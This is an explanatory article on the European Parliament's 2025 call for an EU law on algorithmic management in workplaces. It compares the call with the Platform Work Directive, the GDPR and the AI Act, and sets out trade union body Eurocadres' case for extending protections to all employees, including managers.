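# Eurocadres and the European Parliament's call for an EU law on algorithmic management

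## Algorithmic management, the EU rules that touch it, and Eurocadres

Algorithmic management is the use of software to monitor people at work and make or support decisions about them, such as which applicant gets an interview or which courier gets an order. Digital labour platforms first used it on a large scale, and ordinary employers have since followed. EU law regulates it in detail for platforms and only in part elsewhere. In November 2025 the European Parliament's Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (the Employment Committee) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules for workplaces in general. The full Parliament adopted a softened version of the request on 17 December 2025. Eurocadres, the European trade union body for professionals and managers, backed the request and wants all employees to have the protections that platform workers already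 have.

### What counts as algorithmic management

The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems. It takes the meaning of both terms from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, which deals with the working conditions of couriers, drivers and others who get their work through digital platforms.

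Article 2 of the directive defines an automated monitoring system as one that carries out or supports electronic monitoring, supervision or evaluation of people's work performance or their activities in the work environment. An automated decision-making system is one that electronically takes or supports decisions that "significantly affect" them. The article's examples are decisions on recruitment, the allocation of assignments, earnings, safety and health, working time, access to training, promotion, and contractual status, including account suspension. The list is open because the words "in particular" introduce it.

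In the directive, these definitions apply only to people who do platform work. Parliament wants them to apply to every worker and employer in the Union, where the words "or support" would greatly affect how many systems the law covers.

The definition covers systems that support decisions as well as those that take them, so it includes a tool that ranks CVs. For example, a company might receive 300 applications, use software to score them, and have a recruiter read the top twenty and hire one. The recruiter makes the choice, but the software supports it by determining which twenty applications the recruiter sees. If the definition covered only systems that take decisions, the company could argue that its tool fell outside it.

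A shift-planning spreadsheet is harder to classify. Suppose a shop manager types names into an empty grid. Read literally, the definition has no minimum level of sophistication, and the spreadsheet is electronic and helps the manager plan working time, which is on the list. Only the word "automated" in the defined term excludes it. Now suppose formulas in the spreadsheet sort the staff by availability and past sales and propose a rota, which the manager approves. That is automated support for a decision on working time, so it very probably counts, although few people would call it AI. In the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, EU lawmakers describe algorithm-powered systems that replace functions managers usually perform and mention work schedules as an example, but they do not specify how much automation a spreadsheet needs before the definition covers it.

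The last case is e-mail analytics. Software turns an engineer's message count, reply times and hours online into a score, which her manager looks at before her annual appraisal. Collecting these numbers is enough to make the software an automated monitoring system, however they are used. If the appraisal affects her pay or promotion, the software is also an automated decision-making system, even if her manager gives the score hardly any weight. The definition depends on how much the decision matters to the worker, regardless of how much the software contributed to it.

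### What existing EU law gives a worker

The rule with the widest reach is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, including employees and job applicants. *Art. 22 GDPR* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, since Parliament considers it highly unlikely that someone can consent freely where the balance of power is clearly unequal. An employer relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

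Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". The rota that a manager approves and the e-mail score that a manager weighs therefore fall outside Article 22, provided the manager really exercises judgement. The CV ranking is less clear, because nobody read 280 of the applications and the software arguably rejected them by itself. The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case, about a German credit-scoring agency, supports that argument. The court held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the party that receives it draws strongly on it. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the GDPR requires personal data to be processed lawfully,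 fairly and transparently in all of these cases.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making it easier to use automated decisions, as part of a package of amendments to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the current general ban. In spring 2026 Member States' governments removed the change from a draft compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups.

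The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mainly regulates products, whereas Article 22 concerns decisions. Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, support decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the system, which must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before putting it into use. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output has the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision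 were.

All this applies only if the software is AI in the legal sense. The definition in the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A CV ranker trained on earlier hires does this, but a spreadsheet that runs formulas the shop manager wrote does not, so the spreadsheet can be algorithmic management without being AI. An e-mail analytics tool that only counts messages is probably outside the Act, while one that uses a trained model to predict performance is covered.

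The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in the same Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), EU lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the GDPR amendments because they had to extend the deadlines before August. Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and the new date for the systems in Annex III, which include employment systems, is 2 December 2027.

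The Platform Work Directive goes further than either regulation but covers far fewer people. It applies to digital labour platforms, which are businesses that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Its personal data rights cover both employed and self-employed couriers and drivers, but its health and safety rules protect only those with an employment relationship.

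The directive forbids platforms from using these systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work, or to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action. For other uses, platforms must tell people in writing, by the first working day, which systems they use, what the systems monitor, and the main parameters that shape decisions and their relative importance. Platforms must give workers' representatives a detailed version before a system goes into use, and consult them on its introduction and on substantial changes. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

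The directive distinguishes human oversight, the continuing supervision of a system, from human review, in which a person re-examines a single decision. For oversight, a platform must have enough staff with the competence and authority to overrule the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate with workers' representatives how the systems' decisions affect people. Only a human may suspend or terminate an account.

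A courier can demand an explanation for any decision that the software made or supported. If the platform suspends the account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The courier can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it cannot, pay compensation. Because the rules cover decisions that software only supported, the courier keeps these rights even when a human dispatcher made the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR would usually not apply in that situation. Data protection authorities enforce the data-related rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest ceiling.

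Member States had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules don't cover the job applicant, the shop assistant or the engineer in the cases above unless they work through a platform. Parliament points to this gap in its resolution, but employers and unions disagree about whether closing it requires a new law.

### Eurocadres

Eurocadres is the Council of European Professional and Managerial Staff. By its own account, it was founded in Luxembourg on 24 February 1993, after national organisations of professionals and managers decided that they needed a body to act for them at European level. In *Our Positions*, it calls itself the trade union voice of "almost six million professionals and managers". Eurofound (1999), the EU agency for research on living and working conditions, described the people Eurocadres represents as members of unions affiliated to the European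 Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

The ETUC is the main trade union confederation at EU level, with about 45 million members. Eurofound lists Eurocadres among the structures that operate under the ETUC's auspices, while Eurocadres describes itself as "associated with" the ETUC. Under either description, Eurocadres is part of the trade union movement, so its support for a law on algorithmic management does not show that managers as a group disagree with employers. A separate organisation, CEC European Managers, represents managers outside the ETUC and has cooperated with Eurocadres in EU-level talks since 1999.

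Eurocadres has formal standing because it is recognised as a European social partner. According to Eurofound, it is one of three cross-industry confederations, with the ETUC and CEC, that may represent employees in the dialogue under Articles 154 and 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Commission must consult the social partners twice before it proposes social legislation, first on whether the EU should act and then on the content. The social partners cannot veto a proposal, but they may negotiate an agreement of their own instead. They did not do so before the Platform Work Directive, and the Commission went ahead with a proposal.

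Nayla Glaise is the president of Eurocadres, according to *Eurocadres*, a partner page on the site of EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. She already held the post when members met in Porto on 15 November 2023. They adopted a resolution there titled "Legislation needed on AI at work", two years before the Employment Committee's vote, according to Eurocadres' *General Assembly 2023* (2023).

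### How Parliament asks for a law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Article 225 TFEU allows Parliament to request a proposal, which it does through a legislative-initiative report. A committee drafts the report and the full Parliament votes on it. The resulting resolution recommends what the law should contain but creates no rights or duties.

The Employment Committee published its draft on 26 June 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* reported. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party, was in charge. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) prepared a study to support the committee's work.

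An ordinary resolution needs only a majority of the votes cast, but a request under Article 225 needs a majority of all Parliament's members, which is 361 of 720. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. HowTheyVote.eu's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* lists 451 votes in favour, 45 against and 153 abstentions. The request received 90 more votes than it needed, although almost a quarter of those taking part abstained.

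The Commission then has three months to answer, and must give reasons if it declines. Declining is slightly harder politically because the Commission has promised to respond to such requests with a legislative act, subject to the principles of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making. It repeated the promise in its answer of 10 March 2026, about a week before the deadline, but made it conditional on the outcome of the social partner consultation. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), a report by a Brussels news service, described the answer as vague about what the Commission intended to do. Any proposal would still have to pass both Parliament and the Council, and if it took the form of a directive, Member States would need time to write it into national law. They had two years to do this for the Platform Work Directive.

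## What the Employment Committee demanded and what Parliament adopted

Andrzej Buła's draft of June 2025 was more direct than the request Parliament adopted six months later. In the European Parliament's *Projet de rapport contenant des recommandations à la Commission sur la numérisation* (2025), the French version of the draft, he asked the Commission for a directive, set no conditions and attached a complete text in eight articles. Agence Europe reported that all the political groups supported some kind of rules when the Employment Committee debated the draft on 15 July. Buła told members that a directive was "the most appropriate instrument" because the problem concerned the whole single market.

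The committee adopted its version on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The wording was now looser, asking for a "legislative proposal", though Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI* presented it as a continued call for a directive. The committee wanted the proposal only after an impact assessment that included a competitiveness test and a test of the effects on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). This condition already appears in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), in which the German digital industry association Bitkom urged Parliament, before the plenary vote, to reject the report. The committee also turned the eight articles into eleven recommendations, which leave the Commission more freedom in drafting.

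The request became more cautious, but most changes to its content gave employees more protection. The main exception was that it no longer covered self-employed people who work without staff.

| | Buła's draft, June 2025 | Committee text, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the Commission | A directive | A "legislative proposal" |
| Condition | None | Impact assessment with competitiveness and SME test |
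| People covered | Employees and the solo self-employed | Employees, including those hired through an intermediary |
| Systems that require consultation | Those directly affecting pay, working arrangements or working time | Also those affecting evaluation or task allocation |
| Decisions that need a person | Hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes | Also disciplinary action |
| Worker's right to request review of a decision | Not included | Included |
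| Protection from retaliation | Not included | Included |

In plenary on 17 December, members rejected both amendments and deleted the word "legislative" in two places, according to the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2025). The recommendations on information, consultation, data, human control and enforcement therefore passed as the committee had written them.

### Information and consultation

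The recommendations would require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives in writing which algorithmic management systems they use or plan to use. The European Parliament wants the notice to explain what each system is for, how it works and which decisions it makes or supports. The notice should also cover the effects on working conditions and employment status, the data collected and who receives them, human oversight arrangements, and any training offered.

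Workers should have this information by their first working day. The employer must provide it again before any change that substantially affects working conditions, and whenever workers or their representatives ask. Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, tried to delete the right to ask at any time, but members kept it by 472 votes to 74, with 108 abstentions. When they apply, job applicants should learn about any automated decision-making systems used in recruitment.

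Platforms already have to disclose the relative importance of the main parameters behind decisions, while Parliament asks other employers only for a "general description". A shop assistant might learn that the rota software uses past sales and availability, but not which counts for more. However, Parliament also recommends protection at least equivalent to existing EU law, including the directive, so the Commission would have grounds for adding the stricter duty.

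Parliament cites survey figures to support written notice. Fewer than half of workers said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation. However, more than half of employers and managers said they had informed their staff. A written notice would at least leave a record of what the employer had told workers.

For consultation, Parliament relies on Directive 2002/14/EC, which sets general rules on informing and consulting employees. Article 4(2)(c) already requires consultation on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contractual relations. But an employer can describe new scheduling software, or an update to it, as a technical matter that changes nothing substantial. To prevent this, Parliament wants any new system or update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements,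 task allocation or working time to count automatically as a decision likely to lead to substantial changes.

The committee's addition of evaluation matters for tools like the e-mail analytics that score an engineer before her appraisal. Under the June draft, her employer could have argued that the score needed no consultation because it didn't directly affect her pay or hours. Under the adopted text, its effect on her evaluation is enough to require consultation.

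The employer would have to discuss the system's purpose, its effects on workload and health, the data it collects, measures against bias, human review, and training. Directive 2002/14/EC requires the employer to consult on such decisions with a view to reaching an agreement, but the employer can go ahead if the talks fail. Small employers are exempt, since each Member State applies the directive either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Parliament did not ask for a lower threshold.

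### Data that employers could not process

Parliament wants to ban employers from collecting, storing, selling or otherwise processing five groups of data, both during employment and in recruitment:

- emotional, psychological or neurological states, cognitive activity and biometric data
- private communications, including those with colleagues and workers' representatives, unless a legal obligation or the protection of someone's vital interests requires the processing
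- data on workers who are off duty or in private spaces, and real-time location tracking outside working hours or beyond what a task strictly requires
- data for predicting whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action
- the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as health, religion, political opinions and union membership, together with inferences about them.

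Some of these bans are too broad to become law as they stand. The equivalent bans in the Platform Work Directive apply only to what platforms do with automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Parliament's recommendation on banned data omits that limit. Read literally, it would stop employers from filing sick notes, which are health data, even though they need such records to pay sick leave. Parliament probably did not intend this, since the proposal as a whole concerns algorithmic management, but the Commission would have to add the limit. Buła's draft avoided the problem because it banned only inferences about health, religion, union membership and similar characteristics.

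The term "private spaces" is also unclear, because a person working from home is both on duty and in a private space. If the ban covers her, it could rule out even software that records when she logs in. If it doesn't, the Commission would need to define what an employer may monitor in a home office.

### Which decisions need a person

People would have to oversee every decision that algorithmic management makes or supports. The employer would have to designate these overseers and tell workers who they are. The overseers would need the competence and training to follow what the software does, and the authority to override it. Any further human involvement would depend on what the decision is about.

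Only a person could decide whether to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay, or take disciplinary action. Software could still provide a score or a recommendation. The person's decision would then be subject to human review.

The software could make other decisions by itself, including those on task allocation and working time. The worker would have the right to an oral or written explanation within a reasonable time. If she believed the decision infringed her rights, she could ask for a human review. If the review found an infringement, the employer would have to take the necessary steps, such as changing the system or switching it off, and pay adequate compensation for any damage.

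In a hypothetical call centre, software scores employees on call length and customer ratings, and uses the scores to plan shifts. One employee's score falls from 80 to 60, and the software moves her from mornings to evenings. Nobody has to approve the change, because working time is not among the decisions that only a person may make. When she asks for an explanation, she learns that her average call has become longer. Her calls are longer because she began handling complaints a month ago, and these take more time.

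Her contract guarantees her morning shifts, so she asks for a review. A supervisor checks the contract, finds that the rota breaches it, and has to correct the error. If the software has made the same error in other employees' rotas, the employer may also have to change the software.

Without the guarantee, her position would be much weaker. She could still request a review, but the employer would have to provide a remedy only if the decision had infringed a right. A rota that puts her at a disadvantage for taking difficult calls may be unfair but lawful. She might then do better to challenge the whole system. Workers or their representatives could ask the employer to review how the software functions if they had a justified concern about systemic bias, faults or harm to health. Low scores for everyone who handles complaints would be a good reason to ask.

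Three months later her score is still low, and the software proposes a written warning. A warning is disciplinary action, so a supervisor must decide whether to issue it. He might listen to some of her calls, see that they ran long because of the complaints, and drop the matter. If he issues the warning, she has a right to an explanation and the decision is subject to human review. Parliament does not specify whether a second person must do the review, and it sets no deadline, whereas platforms must reply within two weeks.

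The protection is worth little if the supervisor signs every warning the software proposes. In the body of the resolution, Parliament states that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. But the recommendations contain no test for a genuine decision, such as a duty to look at evidence other than the score. A law would need such a test, because otherwise an employer could comply by adding an approval button.

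It can also be hard to tell which rules apply. If the call centre pays a supplement for morning shifts, moving the employee to evenings lowers her pay, so arguably a person must make that decision after all. If software calculates bonuses from monthly scores, the same question arises for every employee every month. Parliament wrote "any changes in remuneration", with no obvious exception for small or routine ones.

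Parliament also leaves unclear how much the software must have contributed. It limits the right to an explanation to decisions that the software took or "substantially" supported or influenced, a threshold that couriers do not face. An employer could therefore refuse to explain a promotion decision to the engineer by saying that her manager had barely looked at the e-mail score, and she would struggle to prove otherwise.

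### Safety, inspections and retaliation

Employers in the EU already have to assess risks to health and safety under Directive 89/391/EEC. Parliament wants them to include algorithmic management in these assessments and to involve workers' representatives. The assessments should cover accidents, ergonomic and psychosocial risks, and undue pressure on workers, and employers should repeat them for each new system or significant change. In the call centre, for example, the employer would have to consider whether staff skip breaks to protect their scores. Parliament warns that performance pressure can contribute to musculoskeletal and cardiovascular disorders and lead workers to disregard safety alerts.

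National labour inspectorates would monitor whether the systems are safe and how they affect workers' health and fundamental rights. Parliament wants the inspectorates to have technical expertise, adequate resources and access to information on request. Data protection authorities would supervise compliance with the rules on data, as they do for platforms. The recommendations mention no fines, although platforms can be fined for breaching the data rules.

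Parliament wants workers who exercise their rights to be protected against dismissal, retaliation and other adverse treatment, and to have access to evidence in legal proceedings. These safeguards matter most for the right to an explanation, because an employee who questions her score is usually questioning the people who decide on her next contract. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, Parliament's text does not expressly extend the protection to the people who oversee the software.

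After the committee vote, Buła described the report as a success for both employers and workers. He said in the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management* that employers would be free to choose their systems and "no reporting or administrative burdens would be imposed". He was right about reporting, because the report does not ask for regular reports to the authorities. But written notices, consultations, explanations, reviews and risk assessments all take time, and would add work for a company that now does none of this for its scheduling software. Parliament itself expects some burden, because it asks for the costs to be proportionate to the employer's size and the level of risk.

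### The deletion of "legislative"

The European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group and Buła's own, had the word "legislative" removed through a split vote, in which members vote separately on part of a text. Members rejected the word by 368 votes to 279 in the paragraph containing the request, and by 374 to 278 in the introduction to the recommendations. Agence Europe, which had reported the committee vote, at first missed the change and then published a correction, *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. The correction attributes the deletion to an EPP amendment, but the official record lists it as a split vote.

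Only seven EPP members voted to keep the word in the paragraph containing the request, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2025). Buła, who had argued for a directive in July, voted to delete the word. The groups to the right of the EPP also voted almost unanimously for deletion. The Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left wanted to keep the word, while the liberal Renew Europe group split 41 to 25 in favour of keeping it.

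The deletion changes little legally, since the Commission could decline the request with or without the word. But the Commission can now argue that something weaker, such as a proposal for a non-binding recommendation, would also answer the request.

That argument is weak, because Parliament kept the treaty articles it wants the proposal to be based on. One of them, Article 153(2)(b) TFEU, provides for minimum requirements on working conditions "by means of directives". Parliament also asks for bans, individual rights and powers for inspectorates, which a non-binding text cannot create. It even kept the word "legislation" elsewhere, in a paragraph on avoiding duplication in "any legislation and initiatives" on algorithmic management. Patriots for Europe tried to delete the word there and lost by 486 votes to 159.

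The impact assessment could matter more than the missing word. The Commission normally carries out such an assessment before proposing a law with significant effects. But Parliament asks for a proposal based on "the result" of the assessment, and prefaces its recommendations with "if the Commission" submits one. If the assessment found that the costs to small companies outweighed the benefits, the Commission could decline to act and claim, with some justification, that it had done what Parliament asked. The committee had already accepted this condition in November, so it did not originate in the plenary.

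The deletion did more damage politically. If the Commission prefers not to legislate, it can point out that 368 members refused to ask for a law, and it would need many of their votes to pass one. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, a report for the news service MLex, that the Commission was itself divided over including such measures in the Quality Jobs Act, its planned initiative on working conditions. He thought the ambiguous vote was unlikely to break the deadlock.

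However, the EPP did not reject the report's content. Parliament approved the request for a proposal, without the disputed word, by 525 votes to 55, with 72 abstentions. It then adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The EPP voted 160 to 9 in favour, according to the group totals, and almost all the abstentions came from the three groups to its right. One of these, the European Conservatives and Reformists, had spoken in July of a "clear and rigorous regulatory framework".

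The final vote also shows that the left had reason to accept the weaker text. The resolution needed 361 votes and would have received only 291 without the EPP's 160. The Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left voted for it, with no votes against or abstentions.

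## Eurocadres' case for covering all employees, including managers

Before its 2023 Porto resolution, *Legislation needed on AI at work*, Eurocadres centred some of its work on digitalisation on a voluntary framework agreement. Europe's main trade union and employer organisations signed the agreement in 2020. It covers subjects including human control of AI and limits on surveillance. National unions and employers had three years to put it into practice themselves.

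Eurocadres ran a two-year EU-funded project to help unions of professionals and managers use the agreement, and published a good practice guide in 2022. According to one passage in the guide, the lack of a real European or sectoral framework for new technologies had made existing rights harder to defend in many sectors and companies, and the agreement is particularly useful where relations between unions and employers are difficult. But a voluntary agreement is weakest there, because it depends on employers being willing to negotiate. The three years ended in June 2023, five months before the Porto meeting, so the agreement's limits may have been one reason for the call for legislation.

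According to the Eurocadres newsletter article *UE23 keeps AI in spotlight*, Nayla Glaise was among the union representatives at a 2023 Spanish Presidency conference on the future of work. Nicolas Schmit, the EU commissioner for jobs, also took part. Eurocadres also campaigns for a separate directive on psychosocial risks such as stress. The law Parliament requested would achieve a small part of that, since employers would have to include these risks when they assess algorithmic management.

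Eurocadres supported the request, but little evidence is readily available of what else it said or did as the report went through Parliament in 2025. Its position depends on the premises that algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms, that people exposed to it deserve the same protection wherever they work, and that managers need that protection too, even though they are often the ones using the software. This wording is not Eurocadres' own.

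### How far algorithmic management has spread

Estimates range from about a fifth of employees to about four fifths of companies, mainly because researchers counted different things.

The lowest figures come from workers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) analyses the agency's 2024 survey of working conditions. Among EU employees, 19% said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one determined their working hours. People can report only the systems they know about, so the true shares may be higher.

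The European Parliamentary Research Service put the figure much higher, at about 42% of workers. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reported it along with a forecast of 55.5% within five years. The 42% probably rests on a broader definition than Eurofound's. Eurofound's three shares add up to 47%, so they could total 42% only if hardly anyone experienced more than one of the practices. That is unlikely, because software that assigns tasks usually also records how people perform them.

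Surveys of companies give different results again. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, cited a study for the Commission by the research agency Visionary Analytics, which found that about a quarter of European workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. She also cited an OECD employer survey that put the share of European companies using such tools at 79%.

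The gap between a quarter and 79% is partly due to how algorithmic management is defined. The OECD counts software that fully or partly automates assigning, monitoring or evaluating work, according to the online magazine article *Is the algorithm your boss?* (MindLounge, 2026). A company can therefore be counted for using one monitoring tool, even if managers still make all the decisions. The OECD's European figure also covers only France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

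Surveys of companies show higher use of algorithmic management than surveys of workers, partly because a company counts as a user even if it uses one tool for only some of its employees. For example, if eight out of ten companies with 100 employees each used scheduling software, but only for the 25 people in their warehouses, a survey of companies would correctly find that 80% use algorithmic management, while a survey of workers would correctly find that it affects 20%.

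The 42% figure for workers is easy to confuse with one for employers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of EU employers already used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of workers use AI tools themselves, but someone who drafts letters with a chatbot is not necessarily under algorithmic management.

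Even the lowest figures support Eurocadres' case. If software monitors almost one employee in five, the practice has clearly spread beyond platform work. Eurofound found such monitoring especially in finance, information and communications, and transport, and the first two sectors employ many of the professionals Eurocadres represents. But these figures cover whole sectors and don't show how often software monitors managers.

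### Whether the same exposure calls for the same protection

A food courier and a hospital porter might both get their next job from an app that also times them. If the app lowers their pay and a human approves the change, the courier can demand an explanation, but the porter may have no right to one, even if both apps run on the same software.

*Regulating AI in the Workplace*, a conference paper, similarly objects that the EU's current rules risk fragmenting labour relations further by giving platform workers stronger protections than other workers. Its abstract wrongly describes the Platform Work Directive as non-binding, although Member States must achieve the results the directive sets. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, has also called for a legal instrument that would broaden the scope of the directive's provisions.

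However, the courier may have no human manager at all, and if she is self-employed, she usually has no protection against dismissal. The porter has a supervisor he can talk to, an employment contract and perhaps a works council. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that most current tools assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. An employer can reasonably argue that the porter faces less risk and that existing employment law already deals with much of it.

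But the same study found that the tools often make work more intense even with human oversight. Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported more job insecurity and higher demands in almost every respect, including time pressure and emotional demands. Some of this correlation may exist because employers introduce the software in jobs that were already demanding, such as transport. Even so, it suggests that having a supervisor does not make the software harmless.

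Data protection law does not fill the gap either. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The porter's app might give him four minutes for a journey that takes six, even if it collects only the data it needs, stores it securely and shows him exactly what it records.

The premise therefore best supports rules on explanation and review, because someone who loses pay over a wrong score needs to find out why and have it corrected, whatever kind of company uses the software. It gives weaker support to rules that make up for the isolation of platform work, such as the directive's requirement that platforms provide a channel through which the people working for them can contact each other. The porter can already meet his colleagues in person. Eurocadres' demand makes most sense as a common minimum, with some of the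 platform rules still applying only to platforms.

### Managers who are scored and must answer for scores

The OECD survey behind the 79% figure is also the main evidence on managers. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, as MindLounge reported. The managers often thought that the tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. Their most common doubts were that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that the software did not adequately protect workers' health. A little over a quarter of managers named each of these.

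Managers' answers to the OECD survey fit Eurocadres' argument that managers have to answer for systems they do not fully understand. CEC European Managers, the managers' organisation outside the ETUC, made the same point in February 2026, writing that managers remain accountable for outcomes and employee wellbeing as algorithmic control spreads. But the OECD asked managers about tools their companies use on other people. The survey does not show how many managers are scored themselves, so there is much less evidence for the claim that they are also subject to the software.

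The two roles can conflict. Suppose a program gives each of five salespeople a score out of 100 every quarter, and their manager receives a bonus if the average reaches 75. This quarter the scores are 80, 79, 77, 74 and 50, an average of 72, so she will not get the bonus. The program also recommends reducing the commission of the salesman who scored 50.

Under Parliament's recommendations, a person must decide on the pay cut, and in this company that person is the sales manager. She sees from the salesman's record that he took over the customers of a colleague on sick leave. Several cancelled before he had spoken to them, and the program counted the cancellations against him. He would otherwise have scored 70.

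If she corrects the score, the salesman keeps his commission, the team's average rises to 76, and she gets her bonus. The correction is right, but her director may suspect that she made it for the money. If she accepts the score of 50, she loses the bonus and he loses pay, but nobody is likely to question her.

Requiring a person to decide does not solve this problem, because the manager is a person with an interest in the result. Aloisi and De Stefano want EU law to guarantee independent human review. In this case, someone whose pay does not depend on the team's average would have to check the score. Parliament's text leaves this open, so if the salesman challenged the pay cut, the same manager could end up reviewing his request.

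Under a law that covers all employees, the manager would have the same rights as the salesman when her own bonus is at stake, and could ask how the program calculated the average. This is the clearest benefit of such a law for managers.

### Whether she can override the software safely

If she corrects the score, her director might give her a poor appraisal for "ignoring the data". If she worked for a platform, Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive would protect her, as an overseer, from adverse treatment as well as dismissal, and a poor appraisal that made her miss a promotion could well count as adverse treatment.

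Outside platforms, her position would be less certain, because Parliament's protection from retaliation does not expressly mention overseers. As a worker, she could argue that she was exercising a right when she overrode a score. Her employer could answer that overriding scores is part of her job, and that the protection is for people who demand explanations or reviews of decisions about themselves.

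Even if the Commission copied Article 10 into its proposal, some managers might remain unprotected. Article 10 protects people whom the platform has put in charge of overseeing and evaluating its systems. A company could give that role to two specialists at head office and leave pay decisions to line managers. A sales manager who disagreed with the software would then be taking a risk without the specialists' protection. To close this gap, a law would have to protect anyone who, in good faith, departs from a system's recommendation as part of their work.

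Managers could also face retaliation through the software. If the company measures how closely managers follow the software's recommendations, each correction could lower the sales manager's own score, even though nobody decided to punish her. She couldn't object until she found out that the software counts overrides, and Parliament asks employers for only a general description of how their systems work.

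For an organisation of managers, the most important weakness in the adopted text is that it would make managers responsible for overriding bad decisions without clearly protecting those who do.

### Who counts as a worker

Parliament asked for rules that apply to every worker, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management* also reported. Parliament did not exempt managers, but whether the rules would cover senior managers depends on what "worker" means in EU law.

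The EU Court of Justice set out its basic test of employment in the 1986 Lawrie-Blum case, about a trainee teacher. The essential feature, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, is that someone "performs services for and under the direction of another person" in return for pay. The sales manager easily meets this test because, although she has a team, a director can tell her what to do.

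The court's definition of a worker can include even company directors. In the Danosa case (2010), it held that a member of a Latvian company's board could be a worker under the directive on pregnant workers. In Balkaya (2015), it counted the managing director of a German company as a worker under the directive on collective redundancies. He owned no shares, and the shareholders could dismiss him. In Asscher (1996), by contrast, the court found that a director who was his company's only shareholder did not work under anyone's direction. If a new law used the court's definition, it would cover most managers, but not those who control the company they run.

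A law could still treat managers differently. The Working Time Directive, for instance, lets Member States exempt "managing executives" from some of its limits on hours. Parliament did not ask for a similar exemption, but Member States' governments could propose one in negotiations.

Consultation is another weak point because Directive 2002/14/EC lets national law define who is an employee. In Germany, works councils do not represent senior executives, who can elect separate committees with weaker rights. A German executive might therefore have an individual right to an explanation of her score, even though the works council her employer consults about the software does not represent her.

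The adopted text leaves out the solo self-employed, who matter to Eurocadres, which adopted a resolution on trade union rights for the self-employed in 2018. If a freelance engineer worked next to an employed one and the same program measured the output of both, the employed engineer would gain the new rights, but the freelancer would have only her rights under the GDPR and any under the AI Act, unless she could show that she was really an employee.

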